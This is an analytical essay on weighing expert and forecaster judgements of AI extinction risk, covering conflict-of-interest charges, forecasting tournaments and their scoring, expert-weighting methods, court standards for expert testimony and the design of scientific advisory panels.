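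This is reasonable evidence against the publicity charge but weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted favourable rules might prefer its chief executive to give carefully worded warnings and everyone else to keep quiet. A better test for capture is which rules the company supports. If it backs rules that would cost it more than they would cost its rivals, capture is a poor explanation.

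Safety specialists are accused of bias too, because many would lose their jobs, grants and standing if everyone concluded that the risk was negligible. But AI developers would lose far more if everyone concluded that it was high. Neither fact shows how large the risk is. Talented programmers could usually earn more by building AI than by working on its safety, so money probably isn't what first attracts most people to safety work, though it may affect who can stay.

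Funding also affects which questions people study, because a funder worried about extinction will pay for more surveys about it than a funder worried about jobs. Open Philanthropy funded the surveys by Grace and colleagues and the eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts. It also employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report on AI risk. Nobody has shown that this funding changed any respondent's answer.

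More such money may come from AI companies' own staff. *The Flood*, an essay from July 2026, predicts that many employees will become very rich when their companies go public, and that some will spend the money on AI safety policy. Campaigners would then depend partly on the commercial success of the companies they want to restrain.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the charges against the companies clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders held these views before they had companies, and that some employees gave up a lot of money to leave and speak out.

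**Experts outside the companies.** Alexander cites the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, in which just over half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. Most of them, he says, were academics without company ties. That is good evidence that the worry is not confined to people who sell AI, but it doesn't compare the two groups. Grace and colleagues did compare them in the 2023 round. These are the median probabilities that each group gave to the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence:

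| Long-run effect | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The two groups also had the same median, 5%, when asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. If working for a company made people exaggerate the danger or play it down, the industry figures should be higher or lower than the other group's. No such difference appeared, although one did among the toxicologists.

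The comparison has limits. So many people answer in round numbers that two groups can share a median of 5% and still differ noticeably. People in industry were also less likely to reply. More importantly, "industry" means any private employer, and someone who builds fraud detectors for a bank has little to gain from warnings about superhuman AI. The table therefore supports Alexander's claim about the field in general, but provides little evidence about the few companies that critics accuse.

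Alexander also names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, as worried experts without ties to a major AI company. Hinton began warning the public just after he left Google, so he is better evidence for Alexander's point about people who quit than for this one. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried. Critics who suspect corporate motives behind warnings should be at least as suspicious of his lack of worry.

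Experts who are independent of the AI companies may still depend on their ideas. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes looking through the references in a report on AI risk from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and finding that they led overwhelmingly to Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the institutes around them. Any report on this subject would have to cite the people who developed the arguments. But if RAND's researchers adopted those arguments without checking them, their agreement adds little evidence, even though RAND sells no AI models.

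**Leaders' earlier views.** Amodei discussed the danger of superhuman AI in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. This is the strongest part of Alexander's reply, because Amodei can't have invented the worry to promote a company he founded years later. He may still hold the belief sincerely but now express it when it suits the company, which is closer to von Thun's complaint.

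Selection is also a problem. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful had more reason to start an AI company, so we should expect to find that belief among founders whether or not it is true. The 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky and others shows that Amodei did not make the idea up, but it also suggests that his opinion and Yudkowsky's should not count as fully independent.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. A statement that costs the speaker this much is very likely to be sincere. It also goes against the speaker's financial interest whatever the company's motives, because former employees who have given up their shares don't benefit from rules that protect the company.

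Someone who resigns over a risk can be sincere and still be wrong, however. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and 2% of them already believed when they joined that AI would probably end in disaster. Those 100 people could account for dozens of resignations even if nobody saw anything alarming at work. A resignation is better evidence when the person wasn't worried on joining, or can point to something that outsiders didn't know.

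People can gain status as well as money. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes current and former employees comparing their personal probabilities of extinction as if these were badges of identity. In such a small community, a bold estimate may earn respect.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both chose to speak in public, so we can't infer from their figures what a typical colleague thinks. If companies discourage such talk, we can't take their colleagues' silence as reassurance either.

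### What the employees' letter shows

The July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development is harder to dismiss as the work of a few unhappy former staff than the resignations are, because its more than 1,100 signatories still worked at AI companies.

Resigning costs an employee a salary and perhaps shares, but signing the letter was less clearly against employees' interests. A slowdown that applied to every company could reduce the value of their shares, but it could also protect the companies in the lead. Of the 1,134 entries on the list from 28 July, only 80 came from outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. We would expect this if employees supported a slowdown because it would help the leaders, but also if worried people preferred to work at those companies, if staff there had seen more alarming models, or if the letter circulated there first.

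We also can't work out from the signatures what share of employees are worried without knowing how many people saw the letter and why the others didn't sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may have agreed but feared for their jobs. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign because even a small chance of disaster is worth guarding against, while someone who puts it at 50% might refuse because the letter asked for too little. An anonymous survey of everyone at the same companies that asked when they joined and what they believed at the time would be much better evidence than a longer list of names.

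## Judging experts by their forecasts

An expert's job, training and interests matter less if there is a record of predictions to check. Someone who has correctly forecast the next day's weather on 900 of the past 1,000 days is worth listening to, even if they sell umbrellas and would profit from a forecast of rain. Some researchers therefore propose ignoring credentials and weighting people's judgements by their past accuracy. Outsiders would no longer have to choose between groups, since a safety specialist, an engineer and a retired accountant could all take the same test.

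### Status and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did more than anyone to popularize this proposal. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did slightly worse than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They also did worse than simple rules, such as predicting that a trend would continue.

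Specialists were hardly better at forecasting events in their own region than experts on other regions who followed the news. The experts journalists consulted most tended to be overconfident. People who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than people who explained everything with one big theory. Accuracy also fell towards chance for events about five years away, which is a reason to doubt forecasts for 2100.

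Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested status more directly. They asked experts to predict how well they and their colleagues would answer technical questions, then had them answer the questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their predictions were a poor guide to who did. This weakens one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, other experts' opinions of someone's competence, though their opinions may still be a good guide to skills other than estimating quantities.

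Tetlock's later research, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, found people who forecast much better than average and called them superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but the comparison covers only events less than a year away.

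### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts' judgements by each expert's accuracy. Analysts have used his method on nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where data are scarce and experts disagree.

The analyst starts with "seed questions" from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, every expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

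The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from that pattern. If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have, the analyst adds up

s × ln(s / p)

over the four intervals and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the score, so 1 is the best possible and a number near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

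Calibration isn't enough, because an expert can achieve it with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score rewards narrow ranges by comparing the expert with someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over the whole scale. If *r* is the share of the scale that an interval covers, the score is the sum of

p × ln(p / r)

over the four intervals, averaged over the questions.

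The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Suppose all 20 answers are percentages and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values every time. Expert A always says 20, 50 and 80. Expert B takes more risk by giving a narrower range, and always says 45, 50 and 55.

| | Well-calibrated expert | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in lowest interval | 1 | 1 | 4 |
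| In second interval | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| In third interval | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| In highest interval | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Information score | | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| Share of total weight | | 96% | 4% |

B's ranges are almost eight times as informative by this measure, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only two should have. The analyst would therefore rely almost entirely on A for the question that matters. The method also lets analysts set a minimum calibration score, and many would set one that excludes B.

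With only twenty questions, two answers can change an expert's weight a lot. If B had missed six answers instead of eight, three at each end, B's calibration score would have been 0.10 and B's weight would have risen from 4% to 45%.

A bigger difficulty for AI risk is finding suitable seed questions. An analyst could ask experts what the best model will score on a test next year and would soon know who was right, but predicting test scores has so little in common with predicting extinction that success at one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

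### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared how specialists and proven forecasters judged the risk of human extinction. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other dangers. They also forecast nearer-term outcomes, such as the scores of AI models in 2024.

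Participants first answered alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters and specialists then worked in separate teams before joining mixed ones. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to think hard, the best strategy should be to think hard too. But a participant could also do well by guessing which number was popular, without thinking hard about the question.

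These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war and biology | 2% |
| AI specialists | 3% |
| General existential-risk specialists | 4.75% |

The people who studied extinction were the most worried, and their estimate was more than twelve times that of the superforecasters. The gap was smaller for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, which AI specialists gave a 12% chance and superforecasters 2.1%.

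The two groups' forecasts overlapped considerably, despite their different medians. A quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. Selection probably also contributed to the difference between the groups. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members take extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

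Months of argument changed few minds. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, based on an interview with the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, reports that sceptics and worried specialists both put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. By that account, they disagreed mainly about what it would do once it existed, as did opponents in the institute's later eight-week debate.

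The tournament was an imperfect way to test participants' arguments against each other. Some participants complained about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't infer from its forecasts what the same people would say today.

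### What happened next

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The results are in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI had improved much faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

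| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the other forecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the fair figure is probably closer to the ratio for a single outcome.

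Superforecasters did better on green technology, where progress was slower than either group predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists did in both fields, which made them more accurate on green technology but less accurate on AI. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain both results without any special insight into either technology.

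Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But much as in Tetlock's original research, the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But participants who had done well on the resolved questions were about as worried about extinction as those who had done badly, and the correlations were all close to zero. Weighting the participants by their records would have produced much the same figure as ignoring the records.

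This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. The participants were nearly all good forecasters, so there was little variation in skill to measure, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. More questions can be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

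### The expert panel

Forecasts from 2022 are now old, so the institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks, a much broader mix than the AI specialists in the tournament.

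In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians for both groups. The last row comes from four leading AI models, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in September 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this work.

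| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

None of these estimates the risk of extinction, because a catastrophe on this scale could leave more than seven billion people alive. They also don't cover a future in which AI takes control without killing many people.

The experts' estimate for 2100 is now about twice the superforecasters', compared with almost six times for a similar question in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' figure hardly moved (2.1% then, 2.4% now), while the experts' figure fell from 12% to 5% during years of rapid progress in AI. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different experts, not that the two groups came closer to agreeing. A panel with 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers will not answer the way a panel of people who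 study AI would, so anyone relying on forecasts still has to choose whose forecasts to use.

The AI models make it harder to judge forecasters by past accuracy alone. According to the institute, a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of real forecasting questions in July 2026. Yet the models' estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times the superforecasters' estimate. Going by accuracy alone, the two would get equal weight, and their records don't show which is right about 2100. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still have to find out how AI forecasters' skill declines on less traditional kinds of question. The models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent of the human ones.

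Even careful surveys can mislead through their wording. After the panel's first report, readers noticed that the institute had misdescribed answers to a question that asked panellists to predict other panellists' opinions. Predicting that 30% of your colleagues will believe a claim is different from giving the claim a 30% chance of being true. The institute corrected the error.

### What AI researchers expected of mathematics

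The wider discipline has also made forecasts that can be checked. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year. In the combined forecast, AI had an even chance of being able to write a story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list by about the mid-2030s. The even-odds dates for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and for solving a long-unsolved problem were around two decades later.

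The problems researchers had in mind included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in the next round, in December 2024, the median researcher still did not expect such a solution until about 2054.

Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and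 its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The date the researchers had forecast less than two years earlier was about 28 years too late.

Other groups forecast better, but still not well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, gives the median expert's estimate as a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who sits on the panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

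Todd compared several groups' forecasts with events since early 2025. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts were closer. The heads of AI companies, who have the strongest commercial reason to exaggerate, came closest and were only a little too optimistic. This may not justify giving them more weight on other questions, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise whenever progress is rapid. The comparison also covers only eighteen months, and Todd chose which forecasts to include.

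These mistakes bear most directly on estimates of how soon AI will have dangerous abilities. Carlsmith's argument covers that timing in its premise that people can build systems better than the best humans at tasks such as research. Anyone who thought the risk was low because such systems were half a century away now has reason to reconsider.

The mistakes are much weaker evidence about whether people can control those systems, whether governments will act, or whether a failure would be permanent. A researcher can be badly wrong about how soon a machine will prove theorems and still be right that companies will take years to give it control of anything. Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or the economy by now, and so far they have been right.

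Faster progress does affect those other parts indirectly, because it leaves people less time to prepare. When the institute told LEAP's forecasters to assume rapid AI progress, both the optimists and the pessimists roughly doubled their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, according to Insider.gr. Faster progress might also help safety researchers, since systems that can solve open problems in mathematics could perhaps help solve the hardest problems in safety. Nobody has a track record of forecasting which effect will be larger.

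### Whether anyone has special knowledge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the search for the right forecasters is misguided. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that people who estimate the chance of extinction from AI "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that others lack. They republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and argued in a preface that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

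They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but extinction from AI has no close precedents. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a huge one should occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which an outsider could trust only if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

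Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any such record exists. If a forecaster with a brilliant record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because elections are nothing like alien landings. They also claim that ordinary scores can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of coming out ahead on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on another.

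Those enormous numbers depend on a set-up in which only one question in a hundred is about a rare event and the two people answer different questions. A test for exaggeration would need far fewer questions. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Organisers could run such a test on coups, earthquakes and factory explosions to identify people who exaggerate the chance of rare events in general. It couldn't establish that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction from AI.

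The essay adds that anyone who insists on using these estimates should prefer those from superforecasters, because they did better than specialists in past research. The institute's 2025 check weakens that advice, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the specialists did better on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so to them, and that a number without a method behind it is not a justification. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

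Several people have replied in defence of using probabilities. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who has been right about AI, and that probabilities work well alongside scenarios and other tools. Karger has defended them as a shared starting point for policy debate, because people can say whether they are more or less worried than a given group, and why.

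One reader of the original essay made the more damaging point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. That second claim is itself a forecast about extinction. The reader asked why a policy must be helpful if the risk is negligible but need not be helpful if the risk is high.

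This reply rebuts their confidence about restrictions but not their main argument. Estimates of 3% and 0.38% summarise what some people believe, and neither group has shown that its beliefs about extinction follow the facts. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts don't have to express it as a probability and have other ways to describe what they don't know.

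Forecasts of smaller disasters may provide better evidence. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can at least observe the lesser losses that AI causes. The panel has begun to forecast some of these, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists questions on smaller AI accidents and on money lost to cybercrime. If one group foresees such events and another is repeatedly surprised by them, the first group's judgement should count for more on how often AI systems cause harm and how well safeguards hold. Its members would still have no record of forecasting whether humanity could recover from losing control.

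## How courts and official panels choose experts

A judge may have only a few days to decide whether a jury should hear an expert, and can seldom check how often that expert has been right before. Governments face a similar problem when they appoint scientists to advise them on a new technology. Courts have been deciding which experts to hear for long enough that their experience shows how different rules can go wrong.

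### Frye and the question of fields

In 1923 a man named Frye appealed against a murder conviction. The trial judge had refused to let his lawyers call a scientist to tell the jury the result of an early lie-detector test, which relied on the theory that lying raises blood pressure. The appeal court agreed with the judge. Van Orsdel (1923) wrote in *Frye v. United States* that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs."

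Van Orsdel didn't explain in his short opinion how to identify that field. He looked to physiologists and psychologists and found too little support among them. If he had counted only people who gave blood-pressure lie tests, he would probably have found plenty.

The choice of field became important in the 1970s, when American prosecutors were using "voiceprints". A spectrograph turns a recorded voice into a picture of its timing, frequency and intensity. An examiner compares the picture of an anonymous phone call with one of a suspect's voice, listens to both recordings, and decides whether the speaker is the same. This takes judgement because people never say a word exactly the same way twice.

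Oscar Tosi, a professor at Michigan State University, led the main study of voiceprint identification. In about 35,000 trials with the voices of 250 male students, trained examiners wrongly declared a match 6% of the time and wrongly ruled one out about 12% of the time. Six acoustics experts replied that errors would increase in real cases, where callers may be upset or disguising their voices.

Ernest Nash, a Michigan police lieutenant who had helped design the study, testified for prosecutors around the country. The highest courts of Massachusetts and California reached opposite conclusions about his evidence. In *Commonwealth v. Lykus*, Hennessey (1975) ruled that a technique passes the Frye test if the people "expected to be familiar with its use" generally accept it. He also thought examiners would do better in real cases than in the laboratory, because they could take their time and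 decline to answer. Nash had examined 3,300 voices and reached no decision on more than a quarter of them. That suggests he was cautious, but doesn't show how many of his 500 or so positive identifications were right.

In *People v. Kelly*, Richardson (1976) overturned a California extortion conviction that had depended on evidence from Nash, a voiceprint technician. Nash was the only witness to testify about whether scientists accepted voiceprints. He said that people who worked with them considered them extremely reliable, but admitted that most of these people worked for government agencies such as the police. Richardson objected that Nash had "virtually built his career" on the technique, and that a technician could not speak for scientists. Richardson wanted to hear from a cross-section of the scientific community, including opponents of the technique.

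A Maryland case shows how much depended on which experts judges counted. These counts come from witnesses whom Judge Eldridge quoted in his 1978 opinion for the state's highest court. The first two rows are Tosi's rough estimates and leave out the six acoustics experts.

| Group | In favour of voiceprints | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who had worked on voice identification | At least 15 | About 5 |
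| People who had experimented or published, but did not do such work professionally | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| Speech scientists voting at a meeting of the Acoustical Society of America | 0 | 42 |

The trial judge had counted only people with direct experience of the technique, while conceding that speech and hearing scientists in general probably did not accept it. Eldridge rejected this restriction. He thought the field should normally include everyone with enough training to understand a technique and judge other people's experiments on it. Three of his colleagues dissented.

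Eldridge's definition is better than the trial judge's. People who doubt voiceprints are unlikely to become voiceprint examiners, so the examiners' acceptance of voiceprints is weak evidence. The examiners also had little chance to discover their mistakes. Koenig, an FBI agent, summarised a 1979 study that eight independent experts carried out for the National Academy of Sciences. The study found that error rates were almost impossible to determine for most real cases. The experts urged "great caution" and thought the examiners' own association was too narrow to certify examiners. The FBI kept using voiceprints to guide investigations but would not testify about them in court.

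Many judges were less cautious. Most courts that considered voiceprints admitted them, according to the Department of Justice's *Admissibility of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)*.

Eldridge defended the Frye test by arguing that judges and juries cannot run experiments. If they had to settle scientific disputes themselves, one jury might convict on evidence from a technique that the next jury rejected. But under the test, courts may exclude a good new method for years while scientists decide whether to accept it.

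Courts can wait for better evidence because the law sets a default outcome when evidence is lacking. If the prosecution can't prove its case, the defendant goes free. Governments deciding what to do about AI have no such default. Under a strict Frye test, they would have to ignore every estimate of the chance of extinction, including the low ones, because none is generally accepted.

### What Daubert changed

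In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Some states still use Frye. Under Daubert, a federal judge has to check that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable, and may consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
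- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether there are standards for using it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

General acceptance is now only one consideration, so a little-known method can pass if it has done well in tests, and a popular one can fail. This makes it harder for a field to approve its own methods, but it also requires judges to assess error rates and experiments, which few of them are trained to do. Judges who can't evaluate an experiment themselves will often ask what other scientists think of it. The full title of Edmond's *Deflating Daubert* refers to the "inevitability" of general acceptance.

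The US Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other experts who rely on experience. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked at Michelin for ten years, blamed a defect. He would look for four signs of misuse by the owner and infer a defect if he found fewer than two.

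Carlson found slight traces of all four signs but dismissed each as insignificant. He couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000, and there was no evidence that anyone else in the industry used his two-sign rule. The court accepted that experts can learn a lot by looking at tyres, but it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude Carlson's testimony because he had not shown that he could tell misuse from a defect in this tyre.

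The court also said that general acceptance doesn't make testimony reliable if the whole discipline is unreliable, and gave astrology and necromancy as examples. Judges can instead ask how often an expert's method has produced wrong answers, whether the expert is an engineer or a scientist.

### Bite marks

For decades, courts admitted forensic dentists' comparisons of marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. As The Intercept's *White House report concludes that bite mark analysis is junk science* (2016) explains, the method assumes that everyone's teeth are unique and that skin records their shape accurately, but nobody had proved either assumption.

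In 2015, President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) how to strengthen forensic science. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) drew on more than 2,000 papers and examined several methods of matching evidence to a source. The council wanted experiments showing that a method could give accurate results, and did not accept practitioners' experience as a substitute. It found that bite-mark analysis fell far short of this standard. Examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. According to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*, the council advised against spending much on trying to validate the method.

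According to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, the council in effect asked federal prosecutors to stop using not just bite marks but also firearms identification, footwear and hair analysis, and DNA from complicated mixtures of several people. Judges were to refuse such evidence even if earlier rulings had allowed it.

The six council members who prepared the report included a geneticist, a physicist, computer scientists and an Earth scientist, but nobody who worked as a bullet or bite-mark examiner. They consulted practitioners, the FBI's laboratory, judges and statisticians, but drew the conclusions themselves. This prevented forensic examiners from validating their own work, but created a risk that outsiders would misunderstand it.

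Firearms examiners complained that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had overlooked relevant research in its report on forensic science. The FBI and the Justice Department also rejected important parts of the report. The council issued an addendum in response to such comments (PCAST, 2017).

Practitioners may well know of studies that outsiders have missed, but they can settle that by producing them. They had no study showing that examiners could reliably identify who made a bite mark. The objection that the council included no forensic examiners is weaker, because people who have never examined a bite mark can still count how often examiners are wrong.

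### Three scientific panels

A court can reject an expert and still reach a verdict, but a panel that advises governments has to report something. Its members also have to be acceptable to governments that disagree. The UN's climate panel (the IPCC), the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI each have a different way of dividing the power to choose experts.

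| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments and observer organisations | About thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel | Open call for candidates |
| Who chooses | Scientists whom governments have elected to lead the IPCC's working groups | The chair chooses the writers | The UN Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
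| Who decides what the report says | Authors write the chapters, and governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers | The panel |

Most IPCC authors work for universities, research institutes or government agencies. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, so authors can keep to their own fields. The selectors also try to balance regions, sexes, scientific viewpoints, and new and experienced authors. Critics have complained of too many authors from rich countries and too few social scientists other than economists. In 2010 a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, called for clearer criteria for choosing authors.

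Authors are supposed to describe disagreements they can't resolve. They also attach a level of confidence to many findings, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Readers can therefore see which conclusions are disputed, which they couldn't learn from a single figure for the climate consensus.

Governments approve the summary line by line, but the authors can refuse changes that contradict their chapters. Approving the text makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later, but they may insist on softer wording. A full cycle of reports also takes five to seven years, by which time a report on AI would describe systems no longer in use.

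The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, chaired both editions. Most of the writers were academics and other researchers. The advisory panel and people from AI companies and campaign groups commented on drafts, but the chair and writers decided the final text. This limits how far governments or companies can shape the findings and lets the writers keep up with a fast-moving field.

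This arrangement depends too much on the chair. Bengio was already one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, and someone with his views might choose writers who share them, even without meaning to. A sceptical chair could do the same. The report's subject also affects who takes part, since people who study the risks of advanced AI are the obvious candidates to write about them.

One safeguard is to report disagreement openly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report noted that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but took it seriously because of the possible harm. Listing these opinions without averaging them into a single probability is more honest than presenting a false consensus, but ministers who read the report still have to decide which experts to believe.

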